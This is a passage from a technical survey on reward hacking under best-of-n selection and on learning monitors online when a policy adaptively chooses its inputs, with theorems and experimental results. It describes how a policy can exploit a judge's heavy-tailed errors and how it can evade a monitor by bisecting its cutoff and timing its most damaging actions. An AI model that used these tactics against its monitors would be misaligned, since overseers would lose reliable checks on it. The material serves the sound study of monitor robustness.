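Here $u^n$ is the chance that the first $n$ draws all fall below quantile $u$, and $1-u$ is the chance that the next one lands above it. The new sample changes the selection only when it ranks above the current best, and the resulting gain or loss is the difference in $Q$ between their quantiles. Most of the weight lies near $u = n/(n+1)$.

If $Q$ never falls, every term is nonnegative, so more samples never lower true reward on average. At large $n$, only a fall in $Q$ near the top can lower it. Gui and colleagues also proved that the curve of $V_n$ has no more turns than $Q$. When $Q$ rises to one peak and then falls, a developer can stop at the first $n$ where another sample doesn't help, because no larger $n$ will do better.

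To estimate $V_n$ for any $n$ up to $K$, a developer can label a pool of $K$ outputs per prompt and average over all ways of choosing $n$ of them. This gives no guarantee for larger $n$. If two judges have the same $Q$ except in the top fraction $\delta$ of scores, their values of $V_n$ differ by at most $1 - (1-\delta)^n$ times the range of true reward. A defect in the top 0.01% of scores can shift $V_n$ at $n = 256$ by at most 2.5% of the range, which a test could easily miss. At $n = 100{,}000$, the selected output almost always comes from the defective region.

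### What the judge's largest errors look like

Whether $Q$ starts to fall depends on why some outputs get extreme scores. Suppose half the outputs are good, with true reward 1, and half are bad, with true reward 0. Suppose also that the judge's score is the true reward plus a random error. The table gives the probability that an output is good, given its score, for four kinds of error. The first three have a scale of 1 and do not depend on whether the output is good.

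| Score | Gaussian | Laplace | Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | Gaussian, twice as wide on bad outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% | 67% |
| 4 | 97% | 73% | 71% | 14% |
| 10 | more than 99.9% | 73% | 60% | less than 0.1% |
| 100 | more than 99.9% | 73% | 51% | less than 0.1% |

To reach the same score as a good output, a bad output needs an error that is larger by 1. With Gaussian errors, the larger error becomes less likely relative to the smaller one as scores rise, so a very high score is strong evidence of a good output. With Laplace errors, which have exponential tails, the larger error is always less likely by the same factor of $e$, so the evidence stops improving. Student's t has heavy tails, which fall off as a power of the error. An error of 100 is almost as likely as an error of 99, so a very high score carries almost no information about whether the output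 is good.

For any bounded true reward $R$ and independent error, Gui and colleagues proved that

$$\lim_{u \to 1} Q(u) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R\,e^{\lambda R}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda R}]},$$

where $\lambda$ is the rate at which the logarithm of the error's density falls at very large errors. For Gaussian errors $\lambda$ is infinite, and best-of-n approaches the highest possible reward. For Laplace errors of scale $b$, $\lambda = 1/b$, and true reward levels off above the average. With heavy tails $\lambda = 0$, and the limit is the average reward of a random draw. If some $n$ did better than a random draw, there must then be a best finite $n$. For good and bad outputs in equal numbers and Student's t errors with 1, 3 or 5 degrees of freedom, the best $n$ is 5, 11 or about 23. Tripling the scale of the errors hardly moves it.

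With Gaussian errors, true reward improves as $n$ grows, but the remaining shortfall shrinks more slowly than any power of $n$. If even a tiny share of outputs has heavy-tailed errors, true reward eventually falls back to the average. The rarer these errors are, the larger $n$ has to be before the decline shows.

Kwa and colleagues call the return to the average "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Besides their result on policies with a KL divergence near zero, they proved a version for plain selection, in which the developer keeps only outputs that score above a threshold. If the errors are independent of true quality and have sufficiently heavier tails, average true quality returns to its starting value as the developer raises the threshold. If the errors have very light tails and true quality has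 no upper limit, average true quality grows without limit.

Clipping scores to a fixed range rules out the failure near zero KL divergence, but it protects best-of-n much less. Squashing the scores into a range while preserving their order leaves the winner unchanged, and hard clipping only makes the choice among the top-scoring samples random. Kwa and colleagues add that bounding a reward can introduce errors. For instance, a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

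Independent errors, however heavy their tails, leave best-of-n no worse than random choice in the limit. The last column of the table shows that best-of-n does worse than random choice when errors are widest on bad outputs. Even if the errors are Gaussian, an extreme score is then a sign of a bad output. At a large score $s$, the width of the errors affects the log-likelihood in proportion to $s^2$, while the true reward affects it only in proportion to $s$, so the width dominates. In general, best-of-n converges to whichever level of true reward has the widest errors.

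Picking the highest-scoring sample can still fail when the judge's errors average to zero at every level of quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the judge makes unbiased errors only on outputs within one standard deviation of the mean. The highest scores come almost entirely from these mediocre outputs, so selection cannot raise average quality more than one standard deviation above the mean, even though far better outputs exist and the judge scores them without error.

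### The curves measured in 2022

Researchers had measured the rise and fall of true reward before they had this theory. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human labels by treating a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 comparisons, on which they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against the proxies and recorded the gold score. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the curves that fitted best were

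$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method and depend on the proxy's size and data. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back at its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve gets back to its starting level at $e$ times the peak distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence.

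Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger proxy reward models allowed more optimization before the gold score declined. A larger policy gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so Gao and colleagues warned against using KL divergence to compare methods. Adding a KL penalty didn't measurably raise the gold score at a given KL divergence and worked much like stopping early, though they thought this might depend on their training settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods.

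Later theory accounts for the initial square-root rise. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the true rewards of possible responses as independent Gaussian variables with standard deviation $\sigma$. A developer has $M$ comparisons and a KL budget $K$, and each prompt makes a random fraction $p$ of all responses relevant. However the developer uses the data, the gain in true reward satisfies

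$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The first limit follows from an inequality relating averages to KL divergence, which bounds the gain by $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for every $t > 0$. Minimizing over $t$ gives $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The second limit arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the data contain no information about the rest. About $2pM$ of the compared responses are relevant to a given prompt, and the expected maximum of that many Gaussian draws exceeds the mean by at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(2pM)}$.

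The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, and extra data have rapidly diminishing returns. With $p = 1\%$, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the ceiling set by the data by only 46%. Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in gold reward.

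The decline in gold reward needs a different explanation. Gao and colleagues showed that if gold reward is Gaussian and the proxy equals gold reward plus independent Gaussian noise, gold reward rises in fixed proportion to the proxy. If the two variances are equal, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of gold reward. This explains why gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy, but not why it falls. The result on error tails rules out a fall for any independent error whose log-density is concave, including Gaussian and Laplace errors. The 2022 proxies must therefore have had either errors with heavier tails or errors that depended on true quality. Kwa and colleagues favor dependence because the open reward models they examined had light tails, but they acknowledge that OpenAI's models may have been different.

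The quantile identity also gives a reason not to trust the fitted best-of-n curve at arbitrarily large $d$. As $d$ grows, the formula falls without limit, while the true $V_n$ approaches the value of $Q$ at the very top of the scores. The successful prediction at $n = 60{,}000$ shows that the top of $Q$ was smooth in those models, but no theorem guarantees this for other models.

### Where recent experiments found failures

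Gui and colleagues first checked the theory on 162 synthetic combinations of reward distribution, error type and correlation between score and true reward. For each, they simulated 20,000 sets of 512 candidates and counted a downturn only if a 95% confidence interval for the drop excluded zero. Among the 54 main combinations, downturns occurred in all 24 with Student's t errors of 6 or fewer degrees of freedom and in no others. The theory also predicts a return to the average with 30 degrees of freedom, but only at $n$ far above 512. A higher correlation delayed the decline and made it smaller but did not prevent it. At 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from $n = 12$ to $n = 32$.

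In six further combinations, the judge's errors had the largest spread on bad outputs. In four of them, the true quality of the chosen output began to fall within 512 samples, and in the worst case best-of-n ended up worse than choosing at random. One of the judges in these four still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

Failures were much rarer with real reward models. A language model with 7 billion parameters wrote 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems from MATH-500 and 1,319 grade-school problems from GSM8K. Four reward models scored each answer twice, once with the question and once without it. The only statistically supported drop in accuracy as $n$ grew occurred when Tulu-3 8B scored MATH-500 answers without the question. Accuracy peaked at $n = 4$ and had fallen by 6.0 percentage points at $n = 256$, with an interval of 3.2 to 8.8. Among the 1% of answers this reward model scored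 highest, accuracy was 3.1 points below average without the question and 5.4 points above average with it.

The missing question may not have caused the drop, since the significant drop disappeared when the researchers put the placeholder "[Question omitted]" where the question would have been. The original test had also moved the answer into the user's turn of the conversation, a format the model may have handled poorly.

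The widest test used public data with 32 responses per prompt from four language models on five tasks, scored by 13 reward models. Accuracy in the top eighth of scores was lower than average accuracy for six of the 65 pairs of task and reward model, all on the programming benchmark MBPP+. With Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at $n = 2$ and fell 5.9 points by $n = 32$. With three other reward models, choosing the best of any $n > 1$ responses lowered accuracy, and the losses by $n = 32$ ranged from 7.6 to 17.1 points. The incorrect programs with top scores were about 13% longer than other incorrect programs and more likely to parse and to include documentation.

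The damage also depended on which policy wrote the programs. In the top eighth of Eurus's scores, accuracy was 13.0 points above average for programs by Llama 3 8B and 12.7 points below average for programs by Claude 3 Haiku. A developer who had audited Eurus only on Llama's programs would have missed its failure on Haiku's.

Gui and colleagues then tried capping $n$. On half of the prompts, they measured accuracy at the top of the scores and, where it was below average, chose the best cap. They tested the cap on the other half. In the six failing pairs, it raised accuracy by 9.2 points compared with always using $n = 32$. The average gain across all 65 pairs was 0.85 points. Picking randomly among the 32 responses, with higher-ranked ones more likely to be chosen, did about as well. The results also don't show that the audit is better than ordinary benchmarks. Plain ranking accuracy was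 almost as good as the audit at predicting where a cap would help, because the six failing judges were poor overall and ranked only 39% to 54% of response pairs correctly.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies simulated robots whose policy turns camera images and instructions into arm movements. At each decision, the policy proposes $n$ short action sequences, and a physics simulator predicts the result of each and scores it for safety and progress. The researchers introduced errors only to this simulator, by adding noise to object positions or by making the arm respond too strongly or too weakly.

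On one group of tasks near human hands, where the simulated arm over-responded, safe completion fell from 82% to 70% as $n$ rose from 30 to 75, and safety violations rose from 10% to 18%. Each figure is based on 50 episodes, so the fall in safe completion is only six episodes and could be chance, especially since this group was chosen because it showed the effect clearly. Over all 60 task cases and all three kinds of error, going from $n = 1$ to $n = 75$ raised safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0%. A perfect simulator would have raised it to 49.8%, so the flawed one still helped on average but lost about half of the possible gain.

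A second analysis gives firmer evidence of exploitation. The researchers took saved decisions with 75 candidate actions each, considered only the first $n$, discarded every action that the noisy simulator predicted to be unsafe, and chose the highest-scoring action left. The number of decisions where the chosen action was unsafe rose from 95 at $n = 5$ to 161 at $n = 75$. No filter based on the same predictions can catch these actions, because the simulator did not predict them to be unsafe. KL divergence can also accumulate over an episode. At $n = 75$ each selection can add 3.3 nats, and a robot makes up to 40 selections per episode, so the total can reach 133 nats.

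Choosing randomly among high-scoring actions raised safe completion by about 4 points for both kinds of faulty arm response and by 1 point for noisy positions. Reweighting safety against progress helped a lot on tasks near human hands, but it barely changed the average over held-out cases with an over-responsive arm and worsened results with an under-responsive arm.

### Regret bounds and pessimistic selection

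To use the quantile formula, a developer must know $Q$. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) ask what a developer can guarantee from only the judge's mean squared error (MSE) on reference samples. They measure regret as the shortfall in true reward against a comparison policy whose average density ratio is $C$. For any method that only samples from the reference policy and queries the judge, there is a case where this shortfall is at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C \cdot \mathrm{MSE}}$. If true reward lies between 0 and 1, the root-mean-square error is 0.01 and $C = 16$, no such method can guarantee a shortfall below 0.01.

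For best-of-n, they proved that once $n$ is somewhat larger than $C$, the shortfall is at most a constant times

$$\frac{R_{\max}\, C\, \ln(R_{\max}/\sqrt{\mathrm{MSE}})}{n} + \sqrt{n \cdot \mathrm{MSE}},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. The first term is the risk that none of the $n$ draws is good enough, and it falls with $n$. The second is the cost of exploitation. It follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz bound, because the average density ratio of best-of-n is never more than $n$. At the best $n$, the guaranteed shortfall is proportional to $\mathrm{MSE}^{1/3}$, apart from logarithms, and a matching example shows that best-of-n can't do better in general. Cutting the root-mean-square error a thousandfold improves the best attainable guarantee a thousandfold, but it improves the guarantee for best-of-n only a hundredfold.

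The gap closes if the comparison policy's largest density ratio is not much bigger than its average one. This holds when answers are either right or wrong, because the best policy can then raise the probability of every correct answer by the same factor. In that case, best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$ is nearly optimal, but the right $n$ depends on $C$ and the MSE and can differ from prompt to prompt.

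Best-of-n uses $n$ both to search for good outputs and to limit exploitation. Huang and colleagues separate the two with a pessimistic selection rule that samples from the optimum under a chi-squared penalty of weight $\beta$. The rule gives each output the weight

$$w(y) = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{\hat r(y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right),$$

with $\lambda$ set so that the average weight over $n$ samples is 1. It then goes through a set of samples, accepts each with probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. If the judge overrates the 0.1% of flawed outputs by $10\beta$, the rule returns one 1.1% of the time, the same share as with a chi-squared penalty in training, however many samples it may draw. Best-of-n returns one 63% of the time at $n = 1{,}000$.

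With enough samples, the shortfall of this rule is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{C \cdot \mathrm{MSE}} + \beta C + \frac{\mathrm{MSE}}{\beta}.$$

With $\beta = \sqrt{\mathrm{MSE}/C}$, the guarantee matches the lower bound up to a constant and does not weaken as $n$ grows. A developer must choose $\beta$ without knowing $C$ or the MSE, but the loss from a poor choice stays fixed as $n$ grows, whereas the exploitation term for best-of-n keeps growing.

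In experiments with $n = 8{,}192$ and the small language model Phi-3-Mini, best-of-n with a weak reward model lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 5.6% relative to a single draw. The pessimistic rule, with the best $\beta$ for each setting, raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic rule by 12.4%, a difference within the margin of error. Many of the other differences were not statistically significant. The paper's explanation is that the tasks have right-or-wrong answers.

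Jain and colleagues limit exploitation by adding random noise to each score before picking the highest, though their main purpose was to protect the privacy of the people whose preferences trained the judge. With Gumbel noise, the distribution of the selected output approaches the KL-regularized optimum as $n$ grows, and the noise scale acts as the penalty weight $\tau$. Reaching that optimum can take more than 10,000 samples when the reward range is five times the noise scale. If the judge's errors are Gaussian under the reference policy, selection with the right amount of noise also matches the lower bound. But a rare, large flaw does not produce Gaussian errors. If the judge overrates the flawed outputs by ten times the noise scale, noisy selection returns one 96% of the time for large $n$, as does a policy trained with a KL penalty.

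## Learning online against an adaptive adversary

A frozen judge repeats its mistakes for as long as a policy exploits them. A judge that is told the true label after every prediction can correct itself, and learning theory then gives an upper bound on its total errors for any sequence of inputs.

*Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues, 2021) describes the setting as a guessing game over $T$ rounds. In each round, an adaptive adversary selects an input and its true label but shows the learner only the input. The learner predicts the label, and the adversary then reveals it. For a monitor, the input might be an action that a coding agent proposes, and the label might be whether that action is harmful.

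### Halving

Suppose the learner has $N$ candidate judges and one of them is right about every input, but the learner doesn't know which. The halving algorithm keeps every candidate that has agreed with all the labels so far and predicts by majority vote among them. If the vote is wrong, at least half of the remaining candidates were wrong, and the learner discards them. The perfect candidate always survives, so the learner makes at most $\log_2 N$ mistakes, which is at most 19 for a million candidates.

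This argument holds wherever the inputs come from, even if the policy has access to the algorithm and picks every input to cause a mistake.

For a large neural network, though, the bound is too weak to be useful. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has up to $2^{16\text{ billion}}$ possible settings, so the bound for halving is 16 billion mistakes. Polling that many candidates is also infeasible. *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning* (Voitovych, Block and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2016 result by Hazan and Koren showing that, even for a finite class, a fast way to find the candidate that best fits any given dataset is not enough to make online learning computationally tractable.

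### VC dimension and Littlestone dimension

The number of candidates is a crude measure of difficulty, because some infinite classes are easy to learn. Suppose at most $k$ of infinitely many outputs are harmful. A monitor that passes everything except outputs already labeled harmful makes at most $k$ mistakes.

Two finer measures are standard, and the first is the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that a class of judges shatters, meaning that for every way of labeling those inputs, some judge in the class gives exactly those labels. When inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, a finite VC dimension is enough for learning.

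The Littlestone dimension is defined using binary trees, so that each input can depend on the labels before it. A tree has an input at every branching point and one branch for each label. The class shatters the tree if every path from the root to the bottom matches the answers of some candidate in the class. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest tree that the class shatters.

An adversary can use such a tree to force mistakes. It presents the input at the root, declares the learner's prediction wrong, follows the branch for the other label and does the same with the next input. On a tree of depth $d$, the learner makes $d$ mistakes, and some candidate still agrees with every label.

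A learner can also make at most $d$ mistakes. For each possible label, it computes the Littlestone dimension of the candidates that would remain, and predicts the label with the higher dimension. The two groups cannot both have dimension $d$, because joining their trees under a new root would give a tree of depth $d+1$. Each mistake therefore lowers the dimension by at least one. Blanchard and Kpotufe note that the Littlestone dimension of a finite class is at most $\log_2 N$, so this guarantee is never worse than halving's.

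### Learning a cutoff

Suppose a monitor receives a risk score from 1 to 1,024 for each output, and outputs at or above some unknown cutoff are harmful. There are 1,024 possible cutoffs, so the halving algorithm makes at most 10 mistakes. A policy that bisects the range can force all 10. It starts with an output that scores 512. If the monitor predicts "harmful" and is wrong, the cutoff must be above 512, and the policy next chooses an output that scores 768. Each mistake halves the range of possible cutoffs, so only one is left after 10 mistakes.

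On a continuous scale from 0 to 1, a policy can keep halving the range of possible cutoffs forever, so it can force a mistake in every round. The class of cutoffs therefore has infinite Littlestone dimension. Its VC dimension is 1, because a cutoff can give any single score either label but cannot label the lower of two scores harmful and the higher one harmless.

The policy can do this kind of damage without any control over the labels. Suppose the true cutoff is drawn uniformly at random before the first round, and the policy always sends the midpoint of the range of cutoffs consistent with past labels. Given what the monitor has seen, both labels are then equally likely in each round, so every learner is wrong in half of all rounds on average.

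Computers store scores with finite precision, which limits the number of mistakes when there is only a single score. Double-precision arithmetic has about $2^{62}$ numbers between 0 and 1, so halving would make at most 62 mistakes. Realistic judges use many features, which makes the bound much larger. For a monitor that takes a weighted sum of 4,000 features, with 16 bits per weight, the halving bound is 64,000 mistakes.

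### When no candidate is perfect

If every candidate makes some mistakes, the adversary can keep the learner making mistakes forever. Theorists therefore bound regret instead, which here means the number of mistakes the learner makes beyond those of the best fixed candidate.

The usual method is to treat the candidates as experts and give each a weight, starting at 1. In each round, the learner picks an expert with probability proportional to its weight and uses that expert's prediction. Once the label arrives, the learner multiplies the weight of every expert that was wrong by $e^{-\eta}$, where $\eta$ is a small positive number.

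Let $p_t$ be the learner's chance of a mistake in round $t$, and let $L^*$ be the number of mistakes by the best expert. After $T$ rounds, the total weight is at most $N\exp(-\eta\sum_t p_t + \eta^2T/8)$. It is also at least $e^{-\eta L^*}$, the weight of the best expert alone. Taking logarithms and choosing $\eta = \sqrt{8\ln N/T}$ gives

$$\sum_t p_t - L^* \;\le\; \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8} \;=\; \sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}.$$

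With 1,024 cutoffs, the learner makes at most 186 more mistakes, in expectation, than the best cutoff over 10,000 rounds, or 1.9% of rounds. Over a million rounds, the limit is 1,862 extra mistakes, or 0.19%.

The random choice matters because, as Voitovych and colleagues point out, the natural alternative of retraining after every round and using the candidate with the fewest mistakes so far can fail even when only one input exists. A single new label can change which candidate looks best. Suppose one candidate always answers "harmful" and the other always answers "harmless". An adversary that keeps contradicting the current favorite makes the retrained judge wrong every time, while the better candidate is wrong at most half the time. This attack requires the same input to carry different labels in different rounds, which can happen when annotators disagree or a monitor sees only part of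 what an agent does.

For infinite classes, the Littlestone dimension $d$ again determines the best achievable regret. Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz showed in 2009 that this regret is between order $\sqrt{dT}$ and order $\sqrt{dT\log T}$. Alon and colleagues later removed the logarithm from the upper bound, so the rate is $\sqrt{dT}$ up to a constant.

This result came from a question about sampling. Suppose an auditor keeps a random sample of a stream of inputs, and an adversary sees which inputs the auditor has kept before choosing the next one. If the class has Littlestone dimension $d$, a sample of order $(d + \ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ is enough, with probability $1-\delta$, to estimate within $\varepsilon$ how often each candidate flags an input in the whole stream. The required sample size does not depend on the length of the stream. If the Littlestone dimension is infinite,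 no sampling scheme can guarantee this accuracy, even when the VC dimension is 1.

### What regret compares

Regret compares the learner with the best fixed judge on the inputs that the policy chose. But the policy chose those inputs in response to the learner. It would have learned different behavior under the fixed judge, so the comparison evaluates that judge on inputs it would not have received.

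Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that a learner can even exploit this. If some choice provokes the adversary into inputs on which every alternative also fails, repeating that choice keeps regret low while losses pile up. They proposed comparing the learner with what would have happened if a single choice had been in place from the start. Let $f_t(J_1, \dots, J_t)$ be the loss in round $t$ when the learner has used judges $J_1$ to $J_t$. Policy regret is

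$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^T f_t(J_1,\dots,J_t)\right] - \min_J \sum_{t=1}^T f_t(J,\dots,J).$$

Ordinary regret has $f_t(J_1,\dots,J_{t-1},J)$ in the second sum, so the policy still reacts to the learner's real history.

No learner can guarantee that policy regret grows more slowly than $T$ against every adaptive adversary. Suppose a learner opens with a lenient judge with probability 1/2 and a strict one otherwise. If the first judge is lenient, the policy spends every later round on outputs that all candidates misjudge. If it is strict, the policy sends only outputs that all candidates get right. On average, the learner is wrong in about half of all rounds, while using the strict judge from the start would have avoided every error after the first round. Ordinary regret stays at zero after the first round, because every candidate does equally well on each input. A learner that always opens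 with the strict judge is no safer, since a different policy could send the misjudged outputs after a strict first judge instead.

Mistake bounds avoid this problem because they limit the mistakes the learner actually makes, without comparing them to an imagined history. Halving and Littlestone's rule have such bounds if one candidate is right about every possible input.

When no candidate is perfect, a guarantee requires the policy to forget. Suppose the loss in each round depends only on the current judge and the previous $m$. Arora and colleagues repair any standard algorithm by holding each choice fixed for a block of $\tau$ rounds and then giving the algorithm the block's average loss. Only the first $m$ rounds of each block reflect earlier judges. If the original algorithm has regret $R(T)$, the policy regret is at most

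$$\tau R(T/\tau) + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + \tau.$$

For ten candidate judges and a million rounds, EXP3, a standard algorithm that uses only the losses it incurs, has ordinary regret of at most 1.3% of rounds. If the policy's choices can depend on the last ten judges, the best block length is about 135 rounds, and policy regret is at most 22% of rounds.

A policy in training has a much longer memory, because its weights carry the effects of every earlier score. Regularly restarting it from a saved checkpoint would limit that memory but also discard what the policy had learned.

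### Smoothed adversaries

The bisecting policy succeeds by choosing inputs from an ever smaller range of scores. Rakhlin and colleagues suggested in 2011 that requiring some randomness in the inputs might make such classes learnable. In the modern version, a smoothed adversary is an adaptive adversary restricted to bounded shifts, meaning that the density ratio of its input distribution to a fixed base distribution stays below a cap $W$ in every round.

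The cutoff example shows why this helps. Suppose the monitor knows the base distribution. A score inside the range of possible cutoffs splits that range in two, and the monitor predicts as if the cutoff lies in the part with more base probability. Each mistake then at least halves the base probability of the remaining range. After $\log_2(WT)$ mistakes, that probability is at most $1/(WT)$, so the policy can hit the range with probability at most $1/T$ per round, and the expected number of further mistakes is at most one. With a cap of $W = 1{,}000$ and $T = 1{,}000{,}000$ rounds, the expected total is at most 31 mistakes, whereas an unrestricted policy can force a million.

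Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021) proved in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* that a finite VC dimension $d$ is enough in general. Their learner replaces the infinite class with a finite set of stand-ins, chosen so that every candidate has a stand-in that disagrees with it on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the base distribution. About $(41/\varepsilon)^d$ stand-ins are enough. Running the weighted-experts method on them gives regret of order $\sqrt{Td\ln(1/\varepsilon)}$. For any one candidate, the policy can raise the disagreement with its stand-in to at most $W\varepsilon$. Setting $\varepsilon = 1/(W\sqrt{T})$ keeps the expected number of those disagreements to at most $\sqrt{T}$, and $W$ then appears in the regret bound only inside the logarithm.

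The remaining difficulty is that the best candidate is clear only at the end, and an adaptive policy might have steered toward outputs on which one particular pair of candidates, out of infinitely many, disagrees. To rule this out, Haghtalab and colleagues use a converse of the cap on best-of-n sampling. A process that picks from $k$ base samples can reproduce any distribution with a density ratio of at most $W$, except with probability $(1-1/W)^k$. At $W = 100$, 1,375 samples per round are enough to cover a sequence of 10,000 policy outputs with 99% probability. The policy's outputs then lie inside a set of about 14 million independent draws, and standard VC theory limits how many of those draws can fall in any region of disagreement.

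The resulting regret is of order $\sqrt{Td\ln(WT/d)}$, plus a smaller term. Haghtalab and colleagues give a lower bound of order $\sqrt{Td\ln(W/d)}$, so a logarithmic factor is unavoidable. The table compares the upper bound, without its constant, with a frozen judge that has a 0.1% test error. It assumes a VC dimension of 1 and a million rounds.

| Cap on the density ratio | Frozen judge: highest possible error rate | Online judge: excess error rate over the best fixed candidate |
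|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.37% |
| 10 | 1% | 0.40% |
| 100 | 10% | 0.43% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 0.46% |

The frozen judge's error bound grows in proportion to the density ratio, while the online judge's grows roughly as the square root of the ratio's logarithm. But the online judge needs a million correct labels.

### The price of an unknown base and a practical algorithm

For regret to grow only logarithmically with the cap, the learner must know the base distribution or at least be able to sample from it. If the base is a reference policy that the developer controls, sampling is easy. If the base also includes the mix of prompts that future users will send, the developer may not have access to it. *Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning without Knowledge of the Base Measure* (Blanchard, 2024) proves that the best regret with an unknown base is of order $\sqrt{dTW}$, up to logarithmic factors.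 A hundredfold increase in the cap then raises regret tenfold. For some classes no learner can do better, even when one candidate makes no errors.

Computation is another obstacle, because the number of stand-ins grows exponentially with the VC dimension. *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning* (Block, Dagan and colleagues, 2022) studies learners that can call an optimizer to find the candidate that best fits a dataset, much as developers retrain a network. If such a learner must commit to a candidate before it sees the next input, its computing time has to grow at least as fast as $\sqrt{W}$, up to logarithmic factors.

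Voitovych and colleagues found the first efficient algorithm that needs neither a known base nor a perfect candidate. It retrains once per round on all past examples, after adding fresh Gaussian noise to the objective so that one new label can't abruptly change the result. Its regret is of order $d\sqrt{TW}$, a factor of $\sqrt{d}$ above the best possible rate. It doesn't require $W$ or $T$ as inputs.

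Chen and Yu (2026) found a similar rate for predicting numerical scores, such as a reward model's, under squared error with an unknown base (*Agnostic Smoothed Online Regression with Adversarial Responses*). For linear predictors with at least two features, regret grows only as $\log T$ when every input comes from the base itself. It grows as $\sqrt{T}$ whenever the cap is above 1, so even a little freedom to choose inputs changes the rate.

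Under all these rates, a judge with many features needs a lot of labels. A linear monitor with 4,000 features and a constant term has a VC dimension of 4,001. With a known base and a cap of 1,000, reducing its excess error to 1% takes about 760 million labeled rounds, ignoring constant factors.

### Which limits on a policy qualify

Best-of-n sampling from a fixed reference policy meets the smoothness condition exactly, with $W = n$. So does the exact optimum of a KL-regularized objective with clipped scores. When the score range is ten times the penalty weight, $W$ is capped at 22,000. A frozen judge has no guarantee at that cap, but the online bound with a known base is only 31% higher over a million rounds than it would be with no shift. The judge can change between rounds, as long as the score range, the penalty weight and the reference policy stay the same. But a policy that training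 has not brought to the optimum may exceed the cap.

Developers could also enforce a cap directly. They can compute an output's probability under both policies, discard the output if the ratio is above $W$, and draw a replacement from the reference policy. The ratio then never exceeds $W+1$. But this also discards any excellent output that the reference policy would almost never produce.

Caps on single tokens multiply over a long reply. If each of 300 tokens can be at most 1.1 times likelier than under the reference policy, the whole reply can be 2.6 trillion times likelier. The best online bound depends on the logarithm of that number, which is only 29, so the bound rises by about 75%. The guarantee for the efficient algorithm of Voitovych and colleagues becomes useless, because its regret grows with $\sqrt{W}$.

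Neither a KL penalty alone nor a strict KL limit in every round guarantees a cap on the density ratio, because both restrain only the average of its logarithm. After 20 halvings, the uncertain range in the cutoff example has about a millionth of the base probability. A policy with a density ratio of at most 1,000 can hit that range in one round out of a thousand, while a policy with only a KL limit of 1 nat per round can hit it in nearly one round out of ten.

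Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, analyzed how weaker limits affect regret when the learner knows the base. A strict KL limit still allows learning, but their regret bound grows as $T^{2/3}$ instead of $\sqrt{T}$. Over a million rounds, ignoring other factors, the bound is 1% of rounds instead of 0.1%. They left open whether a better algorithm could close the gap. Under a strict chi-squared limit, the bound is only a constant factor larger than under a cap on the ratio, which is another reason to prefer chi-squared to KL. A limit on total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event, is not enough even for cutoffs, because the policy can behave normally most of the time and bisect in the remaining rounds.

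For linear judges, Blanchard and Kpotufe found exactly which limits on the policy's choice of distributions permit learning. Their condition concerns slices, the regions of feature space between two parallel planes. Learning is possible if and only if, for some base distribution, slices with very little base probability also have very little probability under every distribution open to the policy. Learning therefore remains possible when the policy produces entirely new kinds of output, as long as it can't concentrate them in ever thinner slices. A single algorithm succeeds under every limit of this kind without knowing which one applies. A user who can paste any text into a prompt is under no such limit, because they can repeat one carefully chosen string as often as they like.

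### When the errors fall

A bound on total errors does not limit when they happen or how much harm each one does. The monitor with 1,024 possible cutoffs makes at most 10 mistakes, but a policy could send a million easy outputs first and use the uncertain scores only for its most damaging actions. The regret bound for the same monitor allows 1,862 excess errors in a million rounds. At 10,000 rounds a day, all of them could happen on the hundredth day and make up 19% of that day's verdicts.

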